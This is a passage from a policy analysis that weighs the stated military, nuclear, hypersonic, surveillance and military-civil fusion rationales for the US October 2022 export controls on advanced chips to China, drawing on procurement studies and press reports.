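Those papers don't discuss hypersonic weapons, and the reporters relied on former officials and outside researchers for that link. The Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, said it knew of none of its products being destined for military use, and Phytium had assured its Taiwanese design partner that its customers were civilians. The article still makes a strong case that a military centre was running aerodynamic simulations on these chips, and a weaker one about any particular missile. It also shows that such a centre may need little computing power, since a "petascale" machine can have as little as one petaflop, a hundredth of the threshold that BIS set in 2022.

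In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the nuclear weapons laboratory. The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023) compares the laboratory's role to that of the US Department of Energy. The Journal reviewed procurement documents and found that the laboratory had obtained American-designed chips through resellers at least a dozen times since 2020. It also found at least 34 of the laboratory's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. According to Data Center Dynamics, nuclear experts judged that at least seven of these papers concerned maintaining the nuclear stockpile. Straight Arrow News reported that many of the chips went to a unit that studies computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

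This is the most direct public evidence for the claim about nuclear weapons, because it connects a known weapons laboratory with particular purchases and with research on warheads. It fits the October 2022 rule less well. The purchases included Intel's Xeon Gold processors and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards, according to TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear-weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban*. These are ordinary server processors and video-game cards, very different from the data-centre chips that BIS had just restricted, and the graphics cards are slow at double precision. The purchases don't show whether the laboratory couldn't get anything better or found this hardware good enough for much of its work. If it was good enough, the case for the chip controls would be weaker.

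### The reported concern about codebreaking

American officials also worried about China's use of supercomputing and AI, Ana Swanson and Edward Wong reported in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished in October 2022. Intelligence reports described China using these technologies to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to crack the US government's most encrypted messaging. Swanson and Wong interviewed two dozen current and former officials and industry executives, most of whom spoke anonymously.

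BIS didn't mention codebreaking in the preamble. It came closest when it included signals intelligence among the uses of autonomous military systems and said it wanted to restrict computing for "advanced intelligence collection and analysis". Encryption comes up only in a technical remark about how to classify products with encryption functions.

The concern plausibly describes what China was attempting, but a supercomputer has little chance against good encryption. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to go through every 128-bit key, and the US government protects its most secret traffic with 256-bit keys. Faster computers help mainly against encryption that is old, weak or badly set up. BIS may have left the subject out because the evidence was thin, or because officials didn't want to reveal what they knew. If the report is right, officials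 had at least one unpublished reason for the rule that concerned espionage at the time rather than a forecast about AI.

### How much more computing adds

China built its first advanced nuclear weapons with very little computing, and it had modern warhead designs before it owned a petascale computer. It developed its hydrogen bomb without foreign help and completed the work with three tests in 1966 and 1967 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), when the world's best computers were far weaker than a modern phone. Between 1982 and 1984 it conducted five more tests for a neutron bomb and for smaller warheads (NDU Press, 2015). In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, a history of the programme up to 1996, Zhang concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had suggested.

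Defenders of the controls can reply that earlier designers could test their weapons, which today's designers mostly can't do. China conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so Chinese physicists have far fewer measurements and more reason to want good simulations. But they also have less data for checking whether a simulation is right, and a faster computer doesn't provide that data.

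Kristensen and colleagues think that China would probably need new test explosions to develop significantly different warheads. It could instead build simpler designs around a nuclear package it has already tested, with help from advanced simulation and underground experiments that produce little or no nuclear yield. Computing therefore matters most for adapting a tested design or keeping it in service, because it can give designers the confidence to do so. Copying an old warhead doesn't require it, and it probably isn't enough for a radically new one. Some adaptations may also need little computing. For example, China could get a low-yield weapon by disabling the second stage of an existing warhead, as the United States did with one of its own.

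In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for larger ones. China called the charge groundless. The organisation that monitors the test ban confirmed two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day but couldn't determine their cause. If DiNanno was right, Chinese designers didn't think simulation was an adequate substitute for testing. The test would also have given them data to improve their simulations, making fast computers more useful to them.

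The case for computing is stronger for hypersonic missiles. Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado, said in the Washington Post article, which his university republished (University of Colorado, 2021), that designers have to analyse hundreds to thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. He said these were too many to test physically, and that without supercomputers "it could take a decade". More computing helps directly because ten machines can analyse ten times as many variants in the same time, whereas a tenfold increase in speed adds little detail to a single simulation.

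Ye Youda, a leading scientist on China's hypersonic programme in Mianyang, complained that his computer was a tenth as fast as its American counterpart, according to Chen's 2015 South China Morning Post article, *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*. The complaint suggests that computing was a real constraint, although scientists with budgets to defend often say they need better equipment. Other Chinese scientists told the newspaper that machines like Tianhe-2 were "face projects", built to win a place in the world rankings, and that a shortage of good software left much of their power unused.

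The constraint didn't stop China's hypersonic programme. China had already flown three hypersonic tests by then, and in 2019 it paraded the DF-17, a missile with a hypersonic glider. In July 2021 it tested a glider that circled the globe and landed within two dozen miles of its target, according to intelligence sources cited in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos 2021). Wind tunnels and American research also helped the programme. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Development of Hypersonic Missiles and Thought on Hypersonic Defense* argues that China benefited from simulation methods that American scientists shared openly. Export controls on chips can't take those methods back. Because China already had a first generation of these weapons by October 2022, BIS could only hope to slow the next one.

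*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, cites an unnamed source who said that two Chinese machines had passed the exascale mark on the standard speed test in March 2021. That was a month before BIS listed Phytium and a year and a half before the October rule. If the source was right, the rule came too late to keep China from reaching exascale.

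The controls could still affect how many supercomputers China builds and what replaces them. Many supercomputer parts, such as Phytium's processors, come from factories outside the United States, and the foreign direct product rule let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut off that supply. BIS has not treated the problem as solved. In 2025 it added 80 organisations in China and other countries to the Entity List, and its stated objectives included restricting China's exascale computing for military purposes and impeding its hypersonic weapons programme.

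Some of the computing in a hypersonic weapon can run on chips too weak to fall under such controls. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported in 2024 that a Chinese team had used an Nvidia module costing a few hundred dollars to control a hypersonic engine. The module has about a fiftieth of the performance of Nvidia's H100, and US export controls don't cover it. Controlling an engine in flight differs from designing the vehicle, so this doesn't refute Boyd, but it shows that "hypersonic weapons" is too broad a reason for restricting the most powerful chips.

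On this evidence, more computing would mostly save China's designers time and let them change tested weapons with more confidence. That military benefit is a reasonable ground for export controls, though it is smaller than the preamble suggests. This rationale requires no assumption about AI. BIS made the nuclear allegation in 2015, and the physics of warheads and hypersonic gliders does not depend on progress in AI. Engineers can already train AI models to approximate the results of slow simulations, so including this use in the rationale requires no forecast.

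The weapons-design argument is also too narrow to support the whole rule. It justifies keeping powerful computers from weapons laboratories and the supercomputing centres that may serve them. To justify restricting chips for every other buyer in China, BIS needed either evidence that the chips would end up in a weapons laboratory or a concern about some other military use.

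## Artificial intelligence in China's armed forces and in surveillance

Most of the other uses in the preamble involve AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security named faster and more accurate military planning, the surveillance of citizens, and autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. These claims could justify a much wider restriction than the weapons-design argument could, because far more organisations train AI models than simulate warheads.

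The preamble's only forward-looking statement about AI concerns China's announced intention to lead the world in the field by 2030. That goal, which the Chinese government published in 2017, includes no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

Kendler gave AI more weight in her 13 October briefing, where it was the clearest illustration of the concerns behind the rule. She also cited the use of AI in disinformation campaigns that "undermine democratic governance" and stir up social unrest, which BIS had left out of the preamble. She mentioned weapons of mass destruction only when describing the purpose of BIS's older controls.

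Kendler's wording was more cautious than the preamble's. BIS had written that China was already using advanced computing in these ways, whereas Kendler said that AI "can" serve electronic warfare, facial recognition and disinformation. An understanding of the technology is enough to support her claim, but supporting the preamble's also requires evidence of what China does.

### What each use requires

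In electronic warfare, a jammer transmits radio noise or false signals to disrupt an enemy's radar or communications. Older systems compare an incoming signal with a library of known ones and respond with a prepared countermeasure, which fails if the enemy changes its signal. A "cognitive" system uses machine learning to analyse an unfamiliar signal and choose a response during the mission. Signals intelligence uses similar methods to find and identify an enemy's transmissions.

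| Use that officials named | What the AI has to do | Where powerful chips help |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and planning | Find targets in images, combine reports, compare courses of action | Training models; running large language models at headquarters |
| Logistics | Forecast demand for fuel and parts, plan routes | Very little |
| Autonomous vehicles | Recognise surroundings, steer, coordinate with other vehicles | Training and simulation; the vehicle carries a small chip |
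| Electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence | Classify signals and choose a response | Training; the equipment itself uses small or specialised chips |
| Surveillance | Match faces, voices, gaits and number plates | Training; searching large archives of video |
| Disinformation | Generate text, images and voices | Training; running the largest generators |

Engineers could build some version of everything in the table with the AI available in October 2022. Facial recognition was a mature commercial product, and software could already find ships in satellite photographs. GPT-3 could write passable propaganda. Deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) were possible but took more effort than they do now.

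"Decision making" covers the widest range of uses, from a program that speeds up a decision by pointing out a missile launcher in a photograph to a machine that commands an army. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, reports in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) that he heard Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, tell a 2018 conference that an "AI cluster" might come to dominate the command structure in place of humans. Allen notes that the published transcript left out Zeng's talk entirely. An AI commander would have to be much more capable than any system of 2022, but BIS wrote only about speed and accuracy, which a modest program can improve.

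Kendler came closest to describing stronger AI when she quoted the NSCAI on machines that perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person. The commission's point was only that this ability is "a competitive advantage in any field" where a machine has it, and an air-defence computer already had it for one task. A single machine that had it in every field would be close to AGI.

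### From a satellite photograph to a target

In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, which trains officers for China's missile forces, applied for a patent on a system that detects targets in images taken from above. According to a Reuters investigation that The Jerusalem Post republished in October 2025, the application states that the developers trained the model on Nvidia A100s.

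To build a system of this kind, analysts collect photographs and mark objects such as ships or launchers. A computer then runs the model on each photograph, compares the output with the analysts' marks, and slightly adjusts the model's millions of numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times for the whole collection. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed, and the developers can copy the model to a ground station or a drone.

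Suppose a computer goes through 500,000 photographs 100 times, and the model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations to examine one photograph. Training takes roughly three times as much work per photograph, because the computer must also calculate adjustments to the model, so the total is about 30 billion billion operations. An A100 that sustained 100 trillion operations a second, about a third of its peak, would finish in three and a half days. The drone would need a five-hundredth of that speed to examine one new photograph a second.

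A powerful chip is useful for training such a model, but one is enough, and a chip a fifth as fast would finish in under three weeks. The drone itself doesn't need a powerful chip. Developers will train many versions, and more computing lets them try more ideas, but all this still takes a small fraction of the computing an AI company uses.

Large language models, by contrast, take a lot of hardware to train and run. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. That is more than 300 years on a single chip. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) occupies 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, more than a single H100 can hold, and V3 has almost ten times as many parameters. An army that wants to use such a model at headquarters needs data-centre chips there or a connection to such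 chips elsewhere.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Four months before the rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Silicon Twist* by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, then the most detailed public study of the PLA's AI chips. The researchers searched 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 individual AI chips. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of the chips. The researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei, Phytium or other Chinese designers.

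This is good evidence that the PLA preferred American designs, but not that it needed many powerful chips. Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen AI servers. Xilinx and Microsemi are best known for chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, which suit radar and signal processing better than training large models. The A100, the main chip BIS targeted in 2022, came out only in May 2020, so most of the 97 almost certainly fell below the performance thresholds BIS later set. The sample also has gaps. Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* notes that the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, and that the researchers couldn't confirm that any chips arrived.

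CSET concluded that controls aimed at military buyers would probably fail, partly because the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies. It proposed controls based on the technical features of chips, backed by allies, and warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry. BIS chose a control based on technical features but imposed it without waiting for allied support.

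Later evidence can't have been a reason for the rule, but it can show whether officials were right about what the PLA wanted. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for most of what BIS and Kendler had named:

- Decision support. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for software to predict world events, or to find ships, submarines and camouflaged soldiers.
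- Electronic warfare. The PLA sought AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and a library of algorithms for jamming.
- Surveillance. Units asked for cameras that recognise people wearing masks, mostly to guard military bases.
- Disinformation. One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect material in at least ten languages and put new faces on people in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

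Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values decision-support systems partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. But procurement requests show only what units wanted, and the researchers could not tell which projects produced anything that worked. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapon.

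WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Over 540 of the records name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177, the H100 in 58, the A800 in 70 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China after the October 2022 rule. Some of the A100 records may date from before the controls, but the H100 records are less likely to, because Washington restricted that chip before Nvidia had begun selling it widely.

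The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, came from the National University of Defense Technology for a cluster of 474 connected computers, and was far larger than any in CSET's 2020 sample. One cyber unit wanted servers with A100-class AI chips that could run Hashcat, a password-guessing program that doesn't use AI. A logistics force paid for computing time on a commercial company's chips, so there was no shipment for export officials to stop. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages, a sign that the controls had made these chips harder to get.

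Some of the purchases were small. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, enough for two servers (McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). It wanted to use Chinese language models in research that probably concerned how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. According to The Wire China, contracts that Nvidia's Chinese partners won from military-linked or blacklisted buyers averaged about $250,000, and not all of them involved Nvidia products.

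### Chinese language models

The PLA's interest in language models mostly dates from after the October 2022 rule. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of such tenders over six months, on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts for these tools.

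McFaul and Bresnick quote an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help direct groups of unmanned vehicles, to practise "intelligent attack" on computer networks, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

Some claims about these systems are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, according to the Jerusalem Post. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the system probably did little more than score each one with a formula.

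Experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model far too large for small autonomous vehicles, the Jamestown Foundation reports. The foundation describes V3 as a more compact alternative that sometimes assigns targets too aggressively, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. A small drone would need one of the much smaller models derived from them.

The American researchers who follow these purchases don't think the PLA is counting on much stronger AI either. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, describes a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains, according to Hvylya. If they are right, the military-use claim does not depend on transformative AI, even now that many more people expect it.

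### Surveillance

The evidence that China was already using AI in October 2022 is strongest for surveillance, which Allen told a congressional commission in 2023 was China's most significant national security use of AI. In Xinjiang, where the government has targeted the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, iFlytek has helped the authorities identify people by voice since 2017, and SenseTime has done similar work on facial recognition.

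Both companies are among the 28 organisations on which BIS tightened its controls, along with Megvii, Yitu, Dahua and Intellifusion. BIS had put all six on the Entity List in 2019 and 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. In the preamble, it cited supercomputing, military ties or weapons as the reasons for 16 of the 28 listings, but it gave no specific reason for the other 12, which include these six. The 28 do not include Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS did name human rights among the foreign policy interests behind the presumption of denial in its licensing policy.

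The best-known case of American chips in Chinese surveillance is the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center in Xinjiang, built by Sugon, the supercomputer maker with military customers. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the centre since it opened in 2016. Its computers searched video for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. A month after the report, the heads of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) wrote to Intel and Nvidia to ask about their role in the centre.

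Much surveillance, however, runs on chips well below the thresholds of the October 2022 rule. A camera can match faces with a cheap processor. Nvidia's T4, a server card often used to analyse video, performs about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a fifth of the level at which BIS's chip control begins. According to Campaign for Uyghurs, the surveillance-industry publication IPVM found at least eight Chinese police projects that required Nvidia or Intel chips for software meant to detect Uyghurs. That finding does not suggest that the police needed the most powerful chips. Even the Urumqi centre would probably have fallen below the new technical limits, because it was running by 2019, before the A100 existed and when only a handful of computers in the world reached 100 petaflops.

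Training is a better reason for restricting powerful chips. Nvidia posted in 2022 that two Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and software that identifies people by their walk. It told the Associated Press that those relationships had ended and that it does not work with police in China (Fortune, 2025). Chinese surveillance may also use more powerful chips now than it did when the rule was issued. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) states that the restricted chips help power surveillance of minorities and dissidents. Police forces are testing DeepSeek to analyse video, though the Jamestown Foundation notes that they mostly use it to draft documents.

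The thresholds matter less for the six listed companies, because BIS had extended its controls on them to many ordinary chips made abroad. That measure fits the surveillance argument much better than the country-wide chip control does, because it targets known suppliers of surveillance technology and covers the kind of chip they mostly use.

### How many powerful chips an army needs

Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in selling to China as Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the military argument in a July 2025 interview with CNN (2025). He said that China's armed forces would not build on American technology because they "simply can't rely on it", since Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity, including many supercomputers, and didn't need Nvidia's chips to build its military.

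The procurement records contradict the first claim. PLA units have kept requesting American chips, and Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which academics at the defence university and seven other military-linked universities cited the A100. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the PLA's requests specify Chinese technology and that they can't judge how much American hardware the PLA uses. The PLA clearly wants to stop relying on American chips, but it hasn't yet.

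Huang's second claim is harder to refute. An Nvidia spokesman told Reuters that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't enable anything new. The target-detection example supports him, because a single A100 could train a useful model in days. For many weapons, the shortage is likely to be of data. Allen points out that a model learns well only from data that closely resemble what it will process in use, and that a country at peace has few chances to record an enemy's forces at close range. Millions of pictures of faces in Chinese streets don't help train a missile's software to recognize a tank. More chips can't fully make up for the lack of suitable data, although simulated data may help.

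China also relied more on American chip designs than Huang implied. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written in 2024, Allen said that more than 90 percent of the AI chips in Chinese data centres were American designs. The supercomputers that Huang mentioned are a poor substitute for AI chips if they were designed mainly for physical simulation. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the defence university, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

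McFaul and Bresnick's main reply to Huang is that the PLA now wants to use language models from Chinese companies, which trained many of them, including DeepSeek's, on American-designed chips. As far as the two researchers know, these companies, not the government, make China's most capable models, so slowing the companies should eventually slow the PLA too. Bresnick makes the broader case for restricting the chips in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, where he calls access to them "strategically consequential".

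This reply explains why a military rationale might require limits on thousands of chips when the PLA's own orders are often for a few dozen. It was much weaker in October 2022, because DeepSeek did not exist and the military tasks that BIS listed, such as jamming and radar, mostly need small models. An official who already saw large civilian models as the main military danger had to expect them to become much more useful, and neither BIS nor Kendler stated that expectation. It could have been a modest one, since the PLA now uses these models to translate documents and compare images. But it was still a forecast about AI, and it also assumed that the army could use whatever China's technology companies built.

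## Military-civil fusion: why the controls covered the whole country

Officials used military-civil fusion to explain why a rule about weapons and surveillance should apply to every buyer in China. They argued, roughly, that the armed forces can benefit from chips that a civilian company buys, and that neither the exporter nor the US government can tell which companies will help them. When Washington forbids sales to particular military organisations, middlemen buy the chips for them. An exporter usually does know the destination country, so officials concluded that the restriction had to apply to the whole country.

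A civilian buyer can help the Chinese military by reselling chips to it. The buyer can also keep the chips and rent out computing time, as a commercial company did for a PLA logistics force. Or it can train a model and give the military a copy, without the military ever using the chips itself.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", but it was explaining the restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chip factories, not the controls on selling chips. It came closest to applying the argument to chips when it cited a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military hands. It used that precedent to justify a narrower measure, a licence requirement for Chinese companies that send advanced chip designs abroad. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export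 Controls* (2023), the bureau made the point about trade with China in general. Replying to public comments, it wrote that fusion had made it "much more challenging" to identify purely civilian transactions.

Gregory Allen set out the argument for countrywide controls in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* in October 2022. The United States had long been willing to restrict China's military but reluctant to restrict its commercial industry. Military-civil fusion, he wrote, meant that it could no longer restrict the military effectively without restricting commercial industry too. The new controls even stopped sales to American companies running data centres in China. Allen had left the Pentagon by then, so his account is an informed reconstruction of what officials were thinking.

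### Intel chips and other failures of the Entity List

Allen's main evidence is the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS listed in 2015 over suspected nuclear work. The listing ended Intel's direct sales of high-end Xeon processors to the university. According to Allen, shell companies set up to hide the real buyer then obtained the chips for it. The university later built world-leading supercomputers that used the latest Xeons. Allen calls the policy "completely ineffective" against indirect sales.

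The case is good evidence that a determined organisation could get round the list, but Allen doesn't say how many chips arrived or how much more the university paid. The listing did have some effect. The university later replaced Tianhe-2's Intel accelerator chips with chips of its own design, which suggests that it couldn't rely on middlemen for everything.

The nuclear weapons laboratory was also buying American chips through resellers more than 20 years after BIS listed it. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, published in July 2026, describes a slower way to get around the list, through a new company. Former Sugon executives founded a server company, Nettrix, in 2019, the year BIS listed Sugon, and BIS didn't list Nettrix until 2025. Until autumn 2022, exporters could generally sell Nettrix data-centre chips that they couldn't sell to Sugon. The Wire China also found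 that at least 23 of Nvidia's more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers with military ties, most of them on the Entity List.

The failure of list-based controls doesn't prove that a country-wide rule will work. PLA units still requested A100s after October 2022, and military universities still used them. But a country-wide rule moves the first illegal step outside China, where American officials have a better chance of catching it. Under a list, a reseller in Shenzhen could import a chip lawfully and break the rules only when passing it on within China. Under the October 2022 rule, the first unlicensed shipment into China is already a violation, so a smuggler has to deceive a seller or a customs service in another country.

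Allen also pointed out that the controls were based on location rather than ownership, so a Chinese cloud company could order more chips than it needed for its data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus into China. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement beyond China to many other countries and set stricter terms there for buyers with Chinese parent companies.

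### How far fusion had gone

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two specialists on Chinese military technology, found no law requiring companies in China to share their technology with the military, although Mike Pence said as vice president that there was one. Such a law would make the case for a country-wide rule much simpler. In CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), they argue that fusion "remains primarily aspirational". Chinese leaders have been trying to link the civilian and military economies since at least the early 1980s, and Kania and Laskai see Xi Jinping's urgency as a sign that earlier efforts achieved little.

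They describe an arms industry that inefficient state-owned companies still dominate. Private firms face cumbersome licensing and secrecy rules, and those with foreign investors can't get the licences they need to take part fully. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, and mostly in auxiliary roles.

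At that rate, a rule that covers all such companies restricts 49 with no defence work for every one that has some. The rule is probably better targeted than that ratio suggests, because a few large companies buy a big share of the advanced chips, and some of them had military connections. Baidu, for example, had a joint laboratory with the state-owned defence company CETC that reportedly worked on AI for military command.

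Kania and Laskai accept that the Chinese state can force a company to hand over a technology if it wants it badly enough, but they doubt that it can do so routinely. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it eventually delivered the data as paper printouts. In an article published by CNAS (2021) a week after their study, they conceded that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that fusion was "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. Her testimony doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a policy can be important to a government and still be far from succeeding.

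BIS's case didn't require Pence's claim, only that some civilian companies helped the military and that outsiders couldn't tell which. Kania and Laskai partly dispute the second point too, because many of the institutions that work with the PLA say so openly. For AI, however, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published a year before the rule, found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. Both findings can be true, since even a small fraction of China's technology companies is a large number.

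*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) has the best data on this so far. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 different organisations. The researchers classified the 338 that had won at least two contracts by what they disclosed about their ownership.

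Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. The state-owned companies won much larger contracts, worth $242.9 million in total against $100.8 million for the others, though about a quarter of the notices gave no value. Eleven of the 15 most successful organisations were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Less obvious winners included East China Normal University, which an Australian database rates as a low security risk. It won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

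These results support using the Entity List for the largest suppliers, many of which are well-known defence organisations, but count against relying on it for the rest. McFaul and colleagues report that the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in their data are not under US sanctions. They also warn that the data exclude classified contracts, that companies may hide their links to the state, and that nobody can tell whether the fusion policy caused the pattern.

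The study is also limited as evidence for the chip controls, because a company that sells the PLA drones or translation software isn't necessarily giving it access to advanced chips. And BIS could have built a longer list from the same notices, since the PLA published the winners' names, but only after the contracts had been awarded and only while the PLA kept publishing them.

### Costs and alternatives

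With the country-wide rule, the United States gave up a large market. Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Critics of the August 2022 letters argued that Chinese chip designers had been unable to compete with Nvidia and would now gain its customers and the revenue to improve their products. A ban on military buyers alone would have left most of those customers with Nvidia. Allen accepts the critics' reasoning but replies that BIS also stopped foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese designers and restricted the machines China would need to make its own. If he is right, a country-wide ban on sales makes sense only together with controls on manufacturing.

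Companies that commented on the rule also raised the familiar objection about lost research money, and warned that firms unsure of the complicated rules would refuse lawful sales to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it considered such concerns but that they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. It described its controls as "focused", unlike controls on an entire country, and said they did not impair trade for civil applications. "Focused" fairly describes the narrow range of chips covered, but not the range of buyers.

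A less obvious drawback of a country-wide ban is that it gives Chinese companies less reason to refuse military work. Kania and Laskai thought that American policy could discourage Chinese companies with global ambitions from working with the military. A list of restricted companies can do that, because companies want to stay off it. A country-wide ban treats a company that turns down PLA contracts the same as one that seeks them, at least for advanced chips. Supporters of the ban can reply that a Chinese company's refusal offers little protection if the state can overrule it.

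Under one alternative, civilian companies could buy the chips and American officials would visit to check on them. These visits require the Chinese government's agreement. Officials could confirm that the chips were in the right building, but they would have trouble finding out who was renting them over a network or who had received the models trained on them. Some companies proposed relying on their own compliance departments instead. BIS replied that those departments can't replace rules because they follow the rules as written.

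A longer Entity List would spare most civilian buyers, but BIS would have to keep adding new names. Allen noted that BIS had not yet listed Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, even though its customers included blacklisted companies that supplied supercomputers to the military. BIS added it that December. On the day it released the October rule, BIS also changed its handling of the Unverified List, which names organisations whose honesty officials haven't been able to check. Allen estimated that the Commerce Department could now block exports to any Chinese organisation in 60 days. That is far quicker than the six years it took to list Nettrix, but a buyer can set up a new shell company in days or weeks.

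The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also have required a licence for every buyer and then judged each application on its merits. It had done something close to this in April 2020, when it abolished an exception that let exporters send certain controlled goods to civilian users in China and some other countries without a licence. *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) gave much the same reasons as BIS gave in 2022: civilian and military technology were becoming more integrated, exporters had difficulty telling civilian users from military ones, and supposedly civilian buyers had diverted goods to the military. But in 2020 BIS concluded only that the government should review each sale under its existing licensing policy.

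The difficulty of telling military buyers from civilian ones is a better reason for requiring a licence than for presuming denial. To presume denial, officials also had to believe that they couldn't identify safe buyers even after reviewing an application, or that sales to civilian companies were undesirable in themselves.

The United States has reviewed licence applications for the H200 individually since January 2026. According to The Wire China, Reuters reported that licences had gone to a unit of ZTE, a telecommunications company in which one of China's largest missile makers holds a stake, and to Maginfra, a company founded in 2025 and owned by the local government of Jinan. Such buyers are hard to classify. Beijing has blocked most imports of the H200, so there is little evidence of whether individual review keeps the chips away from the military.

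A country-wide ban is at least simple to administer, which matters to an agency with limited staff. Bresnick viewed that simplicity less favourably when discussing Washington's options in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, saying there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

### Where a forecast about AI could matter

The fusion argument applies to any chip with both civilian and military uses. BIS didn't mention AI when it abolished the civilian exception in 2020. It removed references to the exception from several hundred Commerce Control List entries, which ranged from materials and sensors to ships and aircraft engines.

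Military-civil fusion can explain why a control covers every buyer, but not why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to restrict advanced chips, since civilian and military buyers of older chips are just as hard to tell apart. One commenter told BIS that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do.

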